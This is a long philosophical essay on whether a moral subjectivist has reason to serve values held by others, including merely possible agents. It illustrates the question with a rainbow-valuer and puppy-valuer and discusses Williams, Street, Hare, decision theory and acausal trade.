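# Moral subjectivism and the values of others in hypothetical worlds

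## The question and the ideas it needs

Moral subjectivism is the view that what an agent has reason to do depends on what that agent values, and that no standard of value exists independently of agents. On this view, an agent seems to have reason to serve other agents' values only if it already cares about those agents or wants something from them. But some philosophers and decision theorists argue that even a subjectivist has reason to give weight to values they do not hold. A few extend this claim to values that nobody in the agent's world holds, such as those the agent might have had.

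An example with two imaginary agents illustrates the question. One values only rainbows and the other values only puppies, and for each, more is better. Somebody tossed a fair coin to decide which agent to create. It landed heads, so the rainbow-valuer exists and the puppy-valuer was never created. The rainbow-valuer has a large stock of materials that it can turn into rainbows or puppies. Does it have any reason to make puppies?

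The rainbows and puppies come from Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT*, an essay on decision theory in which they stand for two guesses about what humans value. If we instead treat the two guesses as two agents, only one of which exists, the usual reasons for accommodating someone else no longer apply. The puppy-valuer doesn't exist, so it cannot trade, retaliate or feel disappointed, and nobody who exists wants a puppy. But if the coin had landed tails, the puppy-valuer would have the same materials and would be wondering whether it had any reason to make rainbows.

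"Reason" here means a normative reason, which is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*). A motivating reason is one for which somebody actually acts. The rainbow-valuer may never feel any desire to make puppies, and a large part of the dispute is whether it follows that nothing counts in favour of making them. Bernard Williams (1981) pointed out in *Internal and external reasons* that a person can have reason to do many things that he has stronger reasons not to do. So the answer to the question would be yes even if the rainbow-valuer had reason to make only one puppy for every million rainbows.

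### Subjectivism and the views near it

Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, starts from the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether things are valuable because we value them, or whether we rightly value them because they are already valuable. Subjectivists take the first option. Sobel uses "valuing" to mean liking, wanting or loving something, rather than believing that it is valuable, since it is hard to see how believing a thing valuable could make it so. For subjectivists, if chocolate ice cream is better for someone than vanilla, it is because they like it more.

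Most subjectivists add that the attitudes must be accurate about their object. Williams's example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong. Subjectivists can therefore say that people make mistakes about their own reasons. But they cannot correct an agent's values by requiring the agent to want the things worth wanting, because that would bring back the independent standard. Sobel allows only procedural corrections, such as better information or more coherence, which do not rule out any particular object of desire in advance. After all such corrections, the rainbow-valuer knows the facts, has imagined puppies vividly and is consistent, yet still values only rainbows. The philosopher Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics".

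In much of metaethics, "subjectivism" names a different thesis, that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing." Because of this use, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* avoids the label for its broader category. Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* illustrates a well-known objection to this thesis with two people arguing over whether it is wrong to type thank-you notes. If each is only reporting an attitude, both reports can be true, and the two have nothing to disagree about. Subjectivism about reasons avoids this problem because it is not a thesis about what "wrong" means. Sobel even denies that our attitudes determine what morality requires. He admits that if moral requirements hold whatever an agent cares about, a subjectivist cannot also grant them authority over every agent.

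According to Suikkanen, cultural relativism differs from subjectivism mainly in scope. Relativists tie right and wrong to the standards of a community, while subjectivists tie them to the attitudes of an individual. Suppose the rainbow-valuer had grown up among people whose customs honour puppies. A relativist could hold that, by that community's standards, it ought to make puppies. For a subjectivist, the customs matter only if the rainbow-valuer cares about them or if ignoring them would lead to fewer rainbows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes a further choice, between the standard of the person judging and that of the person judged. Subjectivism about reasons uses the standard of the person judged, so my dislike of rainbows has no bearing on what the rainbow-valuer has reason to do.

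An error theorist holds that moral claims aim to be true but that none of them is, which is how an atheist regards the claim that God loves us. A subjectivist holds that there are moral facts but that they are not objective. *Moral Anti-Realism* explains how such facts could exist by comparing them to the price of a diamond. It is a fact that the diamond is worth $1,000, but this depends on what people think of diamonds, while its being made of carbon does not. A subjectivist can think of reasons in the same way. Someone could also be an error theorist about morality and a subjectivist about reasons. They might hold that nothing is ever morally wrong but that the rainbow-valuer still has excellent reason to make rainbows.

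Subjectivism is different from selfishness, though its critics often confuse the two. The rainbow-valuer is not selfish, since it wants rainbows to exist even if it will never see them, and it would give up its life for enough of them. Williams counted loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction and long-term projects among the motives that give a person reasons, and he expected many of these projects to be "non-egoistic". A subjectivist who loves her children, or wants strangers to get what they want, has reason to help them for their own sake. The question about the rainbow-valuer is hard because its values happen to include no such concern for others.

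### Caring, benefiting and being bound

Suppose a puppy-valuer did exist next door to the rainbow-valuer. We can ask whether the rainbow-valuer values its neighbour's good, whether helping the neighbour would serve what it does value, and whether reason requires it to help no matter what it values. The answer to the first question is no, by stipulation. The answer to the second might be yes, for example if the neighbour would give it prisms in return. These are separate questions, and a yes to one settles little about the others. In particular, even if cooperation nearly always serves an agent's values, it does not follow that an agent would be irrational to refuse when it doesn't.

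Kant and Williams are the classic opponents on whether reason itself can bind an agent. Kant thought that it can, and Williams thought that it cannot. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, explain that on Williams's view, the fact that justice requires something gives me no reason to do it unless I also want to be just. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that a rational person must give equal importance to all times, but for Williams, I have reason to care about my distant future as much as my near future only if I have a prudent temperament. Williams himself distinguished the reasons he rejected from Kant's categorical imperatives, which are "oughts" that apply to people whatever they want. Categorical imperatives are usually moral, whereas someone might claim that a man has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, and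 that need not be a moral claim.

A Kantian could accept that reasons come from an agent's values but reply that the values of all fully rational agents converge, so a perfectly coherent rainbow-valuer is impossible. Sobel finds this unlikely. Immorality seems to him mean and selfish but not contradictory, just as a person can make something ugly without making any mistake in reasoning.

### Four kinds of hypothetical world

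A hypothetical world, broadly understood, is a way things might have been. The puppy-valuer "might have existed", but writers on this subject use such phrases for quite different situations.

- **Distant places that exist.** If the universe is large enough, then somewhere beyond the reach of any signal there may be a puppy-valuer that resembles the rainbow-valuer in everything except its values. It is hypothetical only from where the rainbow-valuer stands.
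- **Branches of quantum physics.** Suppose the result of the toss hung on a quantum event. On the many-worlds interpretation both results occur, each in its own branch of reality, and for practical purposes the branches cannot affect each other afterwards. The puppy-valuer then exists in the other branch.
- **Possibilities that never came about.** The coin was an ordinary one and there is only one world. It could have landed tails, it did not, and the puppy-valuer exists nowhere.
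- **Logical impossibilities.** Instead of tossing a coin, the creator looked up a remote digit of pi, resolving to make the rainbow-valuer if the digit was odd. It was odd. A world in which that same digit is even contains a contradiction, although someone who had not done the calculation could sensibly have given it a probability of one half.

Agents can also care about worlds other than their own. The rainbow-valuer might want rainbows only in its own world, or it might also want the puppy-valuer, had it existed, to have made rainbows. The second preference is a cross-world value, and Demski calls agents with such values "nosy neighbors". Demski argues that these values can be coherent even if a world's score depends only on what is in that world, because this world can contain facts that stand in for another. For example, somebody might run a detailed simulation of what would have happened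 after tails, or mathematics might contain a description of it. The agent therefore doesn't have to believe that other possible worlds are real. Demski's example is the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system in which patterns of cells evolve on a grid. Anyone who cares about which patterns occur in it in the abstract, beyond those that someone has run on a computer, already has cross-world values.

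### Expected utility and the prisoner's dilemma

A utility function represents numerically how strongly an agent prefers some outcomes to others. When an agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it can calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results.

In Demski's original story, people are about to build a superintelligent machine to serve human values, and they have narrowed those values down to rainbows or puppies, at even odds. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. A universe full of puppies is worth only 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to produce in bulk. Either universe is worth nothing if humans value the other. A machine that always makes puppies therefore has an expected utility of ½ × 90 + ½ × 0 = 45, and one that always makes rainbows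 has an expected utility of 50. A machine that first finds out which one humans value, and then makes it, has an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95.

This works because a single utility function covers both possibilities. For two separate agents, the sum is not yet meaningful. Doubling every number in the puppy-valuer's utility function would leave its preferences unchanged, so there is not yet a way to determine how many of its units are worth one of the rainbow-valuer's.

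In the next case, both agents exist, on separate islands. Each must decide once, without communicating, how to use its materials, which are better suited to the other's purposes. An agent can use its materials to produce either 2 units of utility for itself or 3 for the other agent. The table lists the rainbow-valuer's total first.

| | Puppy-valuer helps | Puppy-valuer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rainbow-valuer helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
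| **Rainbow-valuer keeps** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. The rainbow-valuer does better by keeping, whether the puppy-valuer helps (5 against 3) or keeps (2 against 0). The puppy-valuer can reason in the same way, so both keep and get 2 each, when they could each have had 3 by helping.

In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, the reader has to imagine two arrested criminals who are perfectly selfish. Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone can do this, so he replaces the criminals with humanity and a machine that wants only paperclips. They compete for a substance that can be used either to cure a fatal disease or to make paperclips. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gains two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion people live and the machine gains none, so the humans'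 temptation to defect is entirely unselfish.

Payoffs in game theory are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay worked out that if both players gave equal weight to their own material gain and the other's, their utilities would be the same in every outcome and no dilemma could arise. A dilemma can still arise if each player cares less about the other's gain than its own. For example, if each cares twice as much about its own gain as about the other's, and a lone defector gains 10 while its victim loses 5, the defector's utility is ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 5 = 5 and the victim's is 0, as in the table.

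### Three theories of choice

Whether keeping is rational depends on how an agent should evaluate its acts. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each act by what it would cause. Nothing done on one island affects the other, and keeping is worth 2 units more whatever happens on the other island, so this agent keeps.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it should expect to be true given that it performs the act. If the two agents think alike, the rainbow-valuer's decision to help is evidence that the puppy-valuer helps too, and if that evidence is strong enough, helping has the higher expected utility. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes the difference between evidential and causal reasoning. Evidential reasoners condition on their own act as they would on any other observation, while causal reasoners treat it as an outside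 intervention and learn nothing from it about the rest of the world.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy, a plan for what to do after each thing it might observe. It picks the policy that looks best from its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and follows that policy even when it learns that the prescribed act will be a loss. An updateless agent can still use evidence. In Demski's sum, the best policy is to find out what humans value and act on it, so an updateless machine would do that.

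*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that whether causal or evidential decision theory gives its followers more expected utility depends on further assumptions. Causal theory does better if the agents' models of their situation are correct and the theory an agent follows affects its utility only through its acts. The second condition fails whenever others treat an agent well or badly because of how it reasons.

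Philosophers and decision theorists have given five main answers to whether a subjectivist has reason to serve values it does not hold. Plain subjectivists say no, unless serving those values also serves the agent's own. R. M. Hare argued that an agent who fully imagines being in another's place comes to have preferences about that situation that match the other's, and must weigh them with its other preferences. David Gauthier argued that the reason comes from bargains that agents who know their own values can each expect to gain from. Others appeal to correlated choice, arguing that in a large universe, an agent that helps gains evidence that similar agents with different values are helping too. A fifth answer is that an agent should keep a commitment it would have made before learning what it values, as if from behind a veil of ignorance.

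## The plain subjectivist answer: only the values I have give me reasons

Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so a party with dancing gives Ronnie a reason to go and Bradley a reason to stay away. *value realism and idiosyncrasy* takes this example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who considers it largely uncontroversial that at least some reasons depend on a person's psychology in this way. If Bradley's parents had been tango teachers, he might have loved dancing, and then he would have had a reason to go. But it would be odd to tell the actual Bradley that he should therefore dance for twenty minutes. Plain subjectivists think it is just as odd to ask the rainbow-valuer for puppies.

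Someone could agree about Bradley and still think parties are a special case, so the plain subjectivist needs an argument that all reasons work like Bradley's.

### Why a reason needs a motive

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for this in *Internal and external reasons*. He uses S for everything that motivates an agent. A person has an internal reason to do something only if doing it would further something in S. An external reason would hold whatever was in S. Williams's test case is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story who comes from a line of soldiers. His family insist that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life, and no amount of reflection on what he cares about would lead him to enlist.

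Williams begins from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on. If Owen enlisted because of the family tradition, that reason would have to appear in the explanation of why he enlisted. The tradition can't explain it alone, because it was there all along while Owen had no wish to join. His coming to believe that the tradition was a reason could explain it, but somebody who believes this has a motive for enlisting, and so now has an internal reason. His family's speeches might sway him into believing it, but a defender of external reasons needs him to get there by reasoning correctly. For Williams, reasoning about what to do has to start from motives. If sound reasoning led from Owen's present motives to the army, he had an internal reason from the start, and otherwise he has no motive from which he could reason his way to the belief.

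A defender might reply that any rational person wants to do whatever there is reason to do, which would give Owen a motive to start from. Williams answers that this general wish can't move Owen towards the army until he believes there is a reason to enlist, and the defender still hasn't explained the content of that belief. Williams allows that people can sensibly call someone like Owen selfish or inconsiderate, but he thinks that calling him irrational is "bluff".

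The same argument applies to the rainbow-valuer. It already knows that it would have valued puppies if the coin had landed tails, and nothing in its S connects this fact with making puppies. Williams accepts the uncomfortable result that someone who has no interest in health, and would have none after full deliberation, has no internal reason to take the medicine he needs. He adds that we hardly ever know this about anyone, and that when we insist the patient has a reason, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. This may also be why it feels wrong to say that the rainbow-valuer has no reason to make a puppy. Real people nearly always have some motive we could appeal to, and the rainbow-valuer lacks one only because we stipulated that it does.

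In *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Asarnow (2019) examines a second argument, which he finds in Williams and Kate Manne. When we advise people by thinking "if I were you", we correct their mistakes about the facts and leave their values alone. We warn the gin drinker about the petrol, but we don't tell him to want tea. If reasons are what this kind of advice is about, they depend on the values of the person we are advising. Asarnow sees no uncontroversial ground for correcting people's factual beliefs but not their values. His own example is Philippa, a bank robber whose plan will fail unless she shoots a guard. On Williams's view she has a reason to shoot, yet most of us would advise her to give up the robbery. A subjectivist can explain the difference in treatment, since a belief about what is in the bottle can be false, but there is no independent standard by which a basic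 value could be mistaken. But this explanation assumes subjectivism, so the "if I were you" argument can't also be evidence for it, and the case for subjectivism has to rest on Williams's argument about Owen.

### Strange values without mistakes

Sharon Street reaches a similar conclusion, though she starts from judgments about reasons and Williams starts from motives. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition: a consideration is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". An agent's reasons therefore depend on the judgments the agent starts with. An ideally coherent Caligula, whose judgments all fit together, might want above all to make others suffer. His judgment that he has reason to torture people would then pass the test, so by Street's definition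 he would have reason to torture them. Saying so doesn't mean approving of the torture, and the rest of us would still have excellent reason to stop him.

Derek Parfit gave a milder example, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, but Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. The case is more complicated if he is indifferent only in advance and begins to care about the pain when Tuesday arrives, because his earlier and later selves then conflict. So Street asks us to imagine someone who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it, and who stays calm, like a monk who can distance himself from the heat of burning coals. Described in this much detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

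Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that such a man may not suffer much on Tuesdays, in which case his preference is ordinary. To isolate the day of the week, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Tuesday, experimenters will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that his usual calm on Tuesdays can't protect him. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he still picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

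This is a good objection to Street's way of making the man look reasonable. She could still accept that he picks Tuesday and deny that he has made a mistake, and the only remaining objection would be the intuition that he has. But even if that intuition is right, it seems to draw on the man's own concerns: he minds pain because of how it feels, and on Chappell's version Tuesday's pain feels the same as any other. The rainbow-valuer isn't inconsistent in this way, because it never valued rainbows for a feature that puppies share. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues more broadly that a fully rational hedonist would recognize that the day doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and that something similar holds for minds vastly more intelligent than ours. If that means recognizing what is worth caring about, whatever one already cares about, the argument assumes the independent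 standard that subjectivists deny.

### Judging other worlds by the values one has

The rainbow-valuer can accept the true claim "If I valued puppies, I would have reason to make puppies." But it doesn't value puppies, so nothing follows from the claim about what it has reason to do.

The rainbow-valuer can still have opinions about the world in which the coin landed tails. Suppose that world contains a hundred puppies, no rainbows and a delighted puppy-valuer. If the rainbow-valuer cares about other worlds at all, it will regard this one as a disaster, and the puppy-valuer's delight doesn't improve it. For the same reason, the rainbow-valuer should refuse a pill that would make it value puppies, because there would be fewer rainbows, even though it would be pleased with its work afterwards.

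The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how a subjectivist can build this into the meaning of "good". A word refers rigidly if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. Suppose "good", when I say it, refers rigidly to the things I actually value, such as joy and love. Then I can truly say that joy would still be good even if I valued only paperclips. This answers a common complaint about subjectivism, that it makes cruelty fine in any world where we have come to like it. The rainbow-valuer can likewise say that rainbows would be good even if it valued puppies.

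But the puppy-valuer could use the same device and say that puppies would be good even if it valued rainbows. Carlsmith makes this point with Clippy, a machine that wants only paperclips and would want nothing else however long it reflected. Clippy can make every claim for its values over ours that we can make for ours over Clippy's. Carlsmith imagines that we and Clippy both arrive at an empty planet. We want to build a utopia there, Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips, and neither side will divide it or trade. If we fight, then on the subjectivist picture our side has no more objective justification than Clippy's would have in a fight with a machine that wanted staples.

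Street had made a related claim about communities that use "good" for different things. She wrote that there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" that determines whose use is right. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) sides with Timothy Williamson's reply that both communities might still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. On this view, minds determine only which truths each community's words pick out. That may well be correct, but it wouldn't help the puppy-valuer, because the rainbow-valuer could know every truth about what rainbow-valuers call good and what puppy-valuers call good, and still go on making rainbows.

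Carlsmith finds the subjectivist picture plausible but thinks it leaves something out. He imagines coming across a group of bored men beating a homeless man for fun. He would want to say "Stop", and he would mean this as more than a report of his wishes or advice about what the men would want on reflection. He would be claiming an authority over them that subjectivism seems unable to supply. He adds that objective values wouldn't supply it by themselves either. If the universe somehow certified that pleasure is the thing to maximize, telling the men that they were failing to maximize it would still only give them information. Carlsmith suspects that part of the missing authority comes from norms that agents with very different values would have reason to commit to, though he admits that this doesn't capture how the beating strikes him.

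In a series of essays on trade between agents who never meet, Stuart Armstrong explicitly assumes the plain subjectivist answer. Each agent in his model sits in its own room, may or may not exist, and can give up some of its own utility to increase that of an agent in another room. If you maximize one utility function but could have maximized another had things gone differently, Armstrong says "you have no responsibility" to increase the other. He says the same about agents who do exist, if they give you nothing in return. He adopts this assumption without argument, to keep the model simple, and warns that dropping it could change the results radically.

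### Room for other people's values

Somebody who cares about other people still has reason to help them, and Carlsmith notes that agents can also value niceness and inclusiveness for their own sake. Another possible motive is a sense of fairness, which Williams discusses in the case of goods that everyone wants but only some people need to contribute to. A selfish person will usually have no reason to contribute, since either enough others will anyway or too few will. A person with a sense of fairness may think, in Williams's words, "somebody, but no reason to omit any particular body, so everybody". According to *Internal and external reasons*, this motive isn't irrational, and we have reason to encourage it in others. But somebody who lacks it isn't thereby irrational, and Williams says that egoists' fault isn't typically irrationality.

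An agent might also value pluralism, meaning a world that contains many kinds of good things. How much this matters depends on the shape of its utility function. Suppose an agent has materials for 100 objects and assigns 3 units of utility to each rainbow and 1 to each puppy. It has some reason to make a puppy but always has a stronger reason to make a rainbow instead, so it makes 100 rainbows. Now suppose that each additional rainbow or puppy adds less utility than the one before, so that the agent's utility is 3√r + √p for r rainbows and p puppies. Its best choice is then 90 rainbows and 10 puppies, which gives it about 31.6 units of utility, compared with 30 for 100 rainbows.

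Most of these motives don't apply to the puppy-valuer who was never created. If I want everyone to get what they want, I have no reason to make puppies in a world where nobody wants one. To have such a reason, I would have to value puppies themselves, or have the specialized desire that things I might have valued should get a share. Street has since looked for a deeper connection between people. According to The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”*, she drew in a later talk on Eastern meditative traditions that emphasize how thin the separation between oneself and others is, and offered this as an alternative to objective values. Her example was Victoria, a hiker with a broken leg. It is easier to see how somebody could recognize herself in Victoria than in an agent who doesn't exist. But in one respect the puppy-valuer is closer to the rainbow-valuer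 than any hiker is to a passer-by, because the same coin toss could have produced either of them.

### Better-informed selves

Many subjectivists do give authority to one kind of hypothetical person, an idealized version of you. On the view Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, what is valuable for you is whatever that version would value. Idealizing might mean adding information, vivid imagination or coherence. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. In another, Denny has $10,000 and is inclined to spend it on a grand piano, though he knows that donating it would save several lives in expectation. If he vividly imagined what saving them meant, he would want to donate.

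Alfred should listen to a hypothetical, better-informed Alfred because that Alfred starts from the actual Alfred's concern for conscious animals and knows more about which things are conscious. This reason doesn't apply to the rainbow-valuer and a hypothetical puppy-valuer, who may know exactly the same facts. Even if both knew every fact, one would still want rainbows and the other puppies, so neither is an improved version of the other.

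The line is clear in this case because each agent has a fixed utility function. Carlsmith imagines Clippy's programmers writing "maximize paperclips" into a slot. They could increase its knowledge and intelligence as much as they liked and check that the slot still held the same words. Humans have no such slot, so in Denny's case it is hard to say whether vivid imagination would reveal what he valued all along or give him a new value. Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether she would have understood something or fallen victim to the book.

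Full information makes this even harder, because no human brain could hold it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being describes its ideal world as light bouncing between microscopic mirrors in patterns he can't understand, and tells him that making happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He doesn't know whether it has seen something precious or has simply become an alien. He concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. Williams saw a similar vagueness in deliberation, with "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thought a theory of reasons should preserve it.

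So a human subjectivist may have to take some selves with different values seriously. If I can't tell whether reflection would lead me to value rainbows or puppies, I have reason to keep both options open, as the people in Demski's original story do. That reason comes from uncertainty about where my own values lead, so it doesn't extend to a person I would have become with a different upbringing if reflecting on my present values would never lead me to that person's values.

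### Values acquired by accident

The rainbow-valuer got its values from a coin flip. It knows that it would have been equally devoted to puppies if the coin had landed the other way, so its devotion may seem to lack authority. Human values also have accidental origins, in evolution and upbringing.

This is a serious worry for someone who believes in independent truths about value. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* that realists can't give a satisfactory account of how evolution's influence on our attitudes relates to those truths. If the influence had nothing to do with them, our attitudes would be right only by a remarkable coincidence. Antirealists don't face this problem, because on their view there is nothing independent for the attitudes to match. Berker (2014) replies in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*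 that the evolutionary origins of our judgments tell us very little about what normativity ultimately rests on. If he is right, evolution doesn't prove subjectivism. But the plain subjectivist needs only the defensive half of Street's argument, that an accidental origin makes a value unreliable only if the value was supposed to track something.

The objector may reply that, reliability aside, it is unfair for one set of values to get everything when the rainbow-valuer's and the puppy-valuer's have equally arbitrary origins. But a rule that divides resources between the things one might have valued itself ranks outcomes. It ranks fifty rainbows and fifty puppies above a hundred rainbows, and the rainbow-valuer ranks them the other way round. Similarly, Armstrong warns that without his stipulation, acausal trade (trade between agents who can't affect one another) might reduce to maximizing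 a single "universal prior utility function". That would be one more utility function, and a plain subjectivist would ask why an agent that doesn't have it should maximize it.

Some people do mind accidents of this sort. Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, quotes Nate Soares, who cares more about the people close to him but disapproves of caring more for some people because of "a trivial coincidence of time and space". Soares therefore has a reason, from his own values, to correct for the coincidence. Carlsmith finds this defence of consistency unsatisfying because it makes consistency one preference to weigh among others, while people who do ethics treat it as a hard constraint. Fairness towards the values one might have had may also be a hard constraint, but anyone who says so has to explain what the rainbow-valuer violates, since its preferences don't contradict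 one another.

If there is no neutral standpoint from which to criticize the rainbow-valuer's values, the reply can't justify them from one either. A plain subjectivist can accept this, because on that view values can give reasons without being justified first. Ordinary attachments seem to work the same way. Parents know that if they had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child and loved that one as much. Few conclude that their love is a mistake, or that they should divert money from their actual child on account of the other one. To persuade the rainbow-valuer, an objector would have to start from something it already accepts. Hare tries to do this by asking it only to imagine fully what being in another's place would be like.

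## Hare's argument from imagining oneself in another's place

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with subjectivists that the world contains no moral facts for our judgments to match. He still believed that anyone who makes moral judgments, knows the facts and reasons correctly must give equal weight to everybody's preferences. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he tried to derive this from the meanings of the words "ought" and "I".

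### What "ought" and "I" commit a speaker to

Hare held that moral judgments are prescriptions. Someone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" accepts an instruction to do it, and Hare thought that accepting a prescription was much the same as having a preference. He also held that moral judgments are universal, in that a judgment about one case commits the speaker to the same judgment about every case with the same universal features. These are the features one can describe without naming an individual. So if I ought to do something to you, you ought to do it to me in a case where we have swapped places.

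The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives an example from his earlier book *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B can simply decide to imprison A. But if B says that he *ought* to, he is committed to C's imprisoning him, which he is unlikely to want. Even if B owed nothing, he would be committed to going to prison if he were ever in A's situation.

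Hare admitted in 1963 that a "fanatic" could escape this argument. A man devoted to the ideal that debtors should have a hard time might accept prison for himself. The rainbow-valuer is a fanatic in this sense. It will say that everyone ought to make rainbows, and that it ought to make them itself even if it comes to value puppies.

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare added a premise that would stop the fanatic. When I imagine being in your place, I have to imagine having your circumstances, body, beliefs, character and desires. Hare claimed that if I fully know what I would want there, I must now want the same thing, equally strongly, to happen to me in that case. Allan Gibbard named this principle Conditional Reflection. It is most plausible for suffering. If I grasp how bad your pain is, and think of it as pain that I would be feeling, I now want it to stop in the case where I am the one feeling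 it. Hare's explanation was that when I call somebody "I", even in imagination, I am partly taking that person's side as well as describing them.

In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) illustrates the argument with a professor who has agreed to meet some students. Suppose first that only one of them, John, is waiting at the department. The weather is beautiful, and the professor's preference for cycling there has strength 4. John's preference that he take the car and arrive sooner has strength 3. The professor then reasons as follows.

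1. If he judges that he ought to cycle, he prescribes cycling both for the actual case and for the hypothetical case in which he is the one waiting, with John's preferences.
2. In the hypothetical case he would be against the cycling, with strength 3.
3. By Conditional Reflection, he is now against it with strength 3 as regards that case.
4. His wish to cycle, which he has to extend to the hypothetical case if he is to make a moral judgment, has strength 4. It outweighs the opposing wish, so he can sincerely judge that he ought to cycle.

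If John's preference had a strength of 5, the professor would have to give up the judgment. Either way, he reaches the verdict of preference utilitarianism, the view that one ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by strength. Hare assumes that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale. On Hare's view, the professor has turned a conflict between two people into a conflict between two of his own preferences, which he can settle as he would any other.

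### The No-Conflict Problem

When I want both to enjoy the sunshine and to arrive early, my wishes conflict because they are about the same journey. But one of the professor's wishes is about the actual morning, and the other is about a morning on which he is John. If he cycles, he satisfies the first wish without frustrating the second. G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson pointed out this gap in Hare's argument in the 1980s, and Rabinowicz calls it the No-Conflict Problem.

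Universality fills the gap when there are only two people, because it makes the professor extend his wish to the case in which he has the opposing wish. But suppose a second student, Mary, is also waiting and opposes the cycling with strength 2. A utilitarian would now tell the professor to drive, since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Yet when the professor extends his wish to the case in which he is John, the opposing preference has a strength of only 3, and in the case in which he is Mary, only 2. His wish is stronger in both cases, since the students' preferences "never have an opportunity to join forces".

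Persson suggested that the professor should pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat the possibilities as equally likely, as the economist John Harsanyi had proposed. Hare didn't want moral reasoning to depend on make-believe, and Rabinowicz agrees: "pretence in, pretence out". Hare's own attempts to bring all the roles into one world were just as strange. Where no single person could occupy the roles in turn, he suggested treating them as a series of vivid dreams that one person has. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"), replies that Conditional Reflection fails for dreams. While I dream that I am a prisoner, I may be desperate to get out, but when I think about the dream after waking, I care much less whether I get out in it.

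Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a different repair in 1996. They write the professor's preferences about the three cases as a list, (+4, −3, −2). To make a moral judgment he needs the same preference about each case, (x, x, x). They suggest that he should choose the x that changes his original preferences as little as possible, just as a careful person who learns something new changes no more beliefs than necessary. If we measure the change by ordinary straight-line distance, x has to minimize

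(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)².

The minimum is at the average of the three numbers, −⅓, so the professor should judge that he ought not to cycle. The average always has the same sign as the total, so this method agrees with preference utilitarianism in any choice between doing something and not doing it.

But there are other ways to measure distance. "City-block" distance adds up the sizes of the changes, |x − 4| + |x + 3| + |x + 2|, like the distance someone walks on a grid of streets. This sum is smallest at −2, which also rules out cycling. But if the preferences are (+6, −1, −2), the average is +1 and the city-block solution is −1, so the two measures give opposite verdicts. For an odd number of people, the city-block solution is always the middle preference, so two mild objections outweigh one wish, however strong. With two people, there may be no single solution. For (+3, −2), every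 value from −2 to +3 is equally good.

Straight-line distance gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern for fairness between people. Rabinowicz is puzzled that a measure of this kind is the one leading to utilitarianism, since utilitarians care only about the total. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a defence of Hare's whole theory, answers that we already average when our own desires conflict, because we weigh each desire by its strength. I think many people do decide that way, but the professor's desires about three separate cases don't conflict yet. It is also less clear why the professor should be conservative about preferences than about beliefs, since someone who drops a belief without evidence gives up something they take to be true, which isn't so when someone stops wanting to cycle.

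Elstein offers an alternative closer to Hare's view. The professor universalizes each preference separately, before he weighs any of them. In the case where he is Mary, he is against the cycling with strength 2. That case has the same universal features as the actual one, so if this preference gives him a moral reason in that case, it also gives him one in the actual case. John's preference carries over in the same way. All three preferences are now about the actual journey, so he can add them up and get −1.

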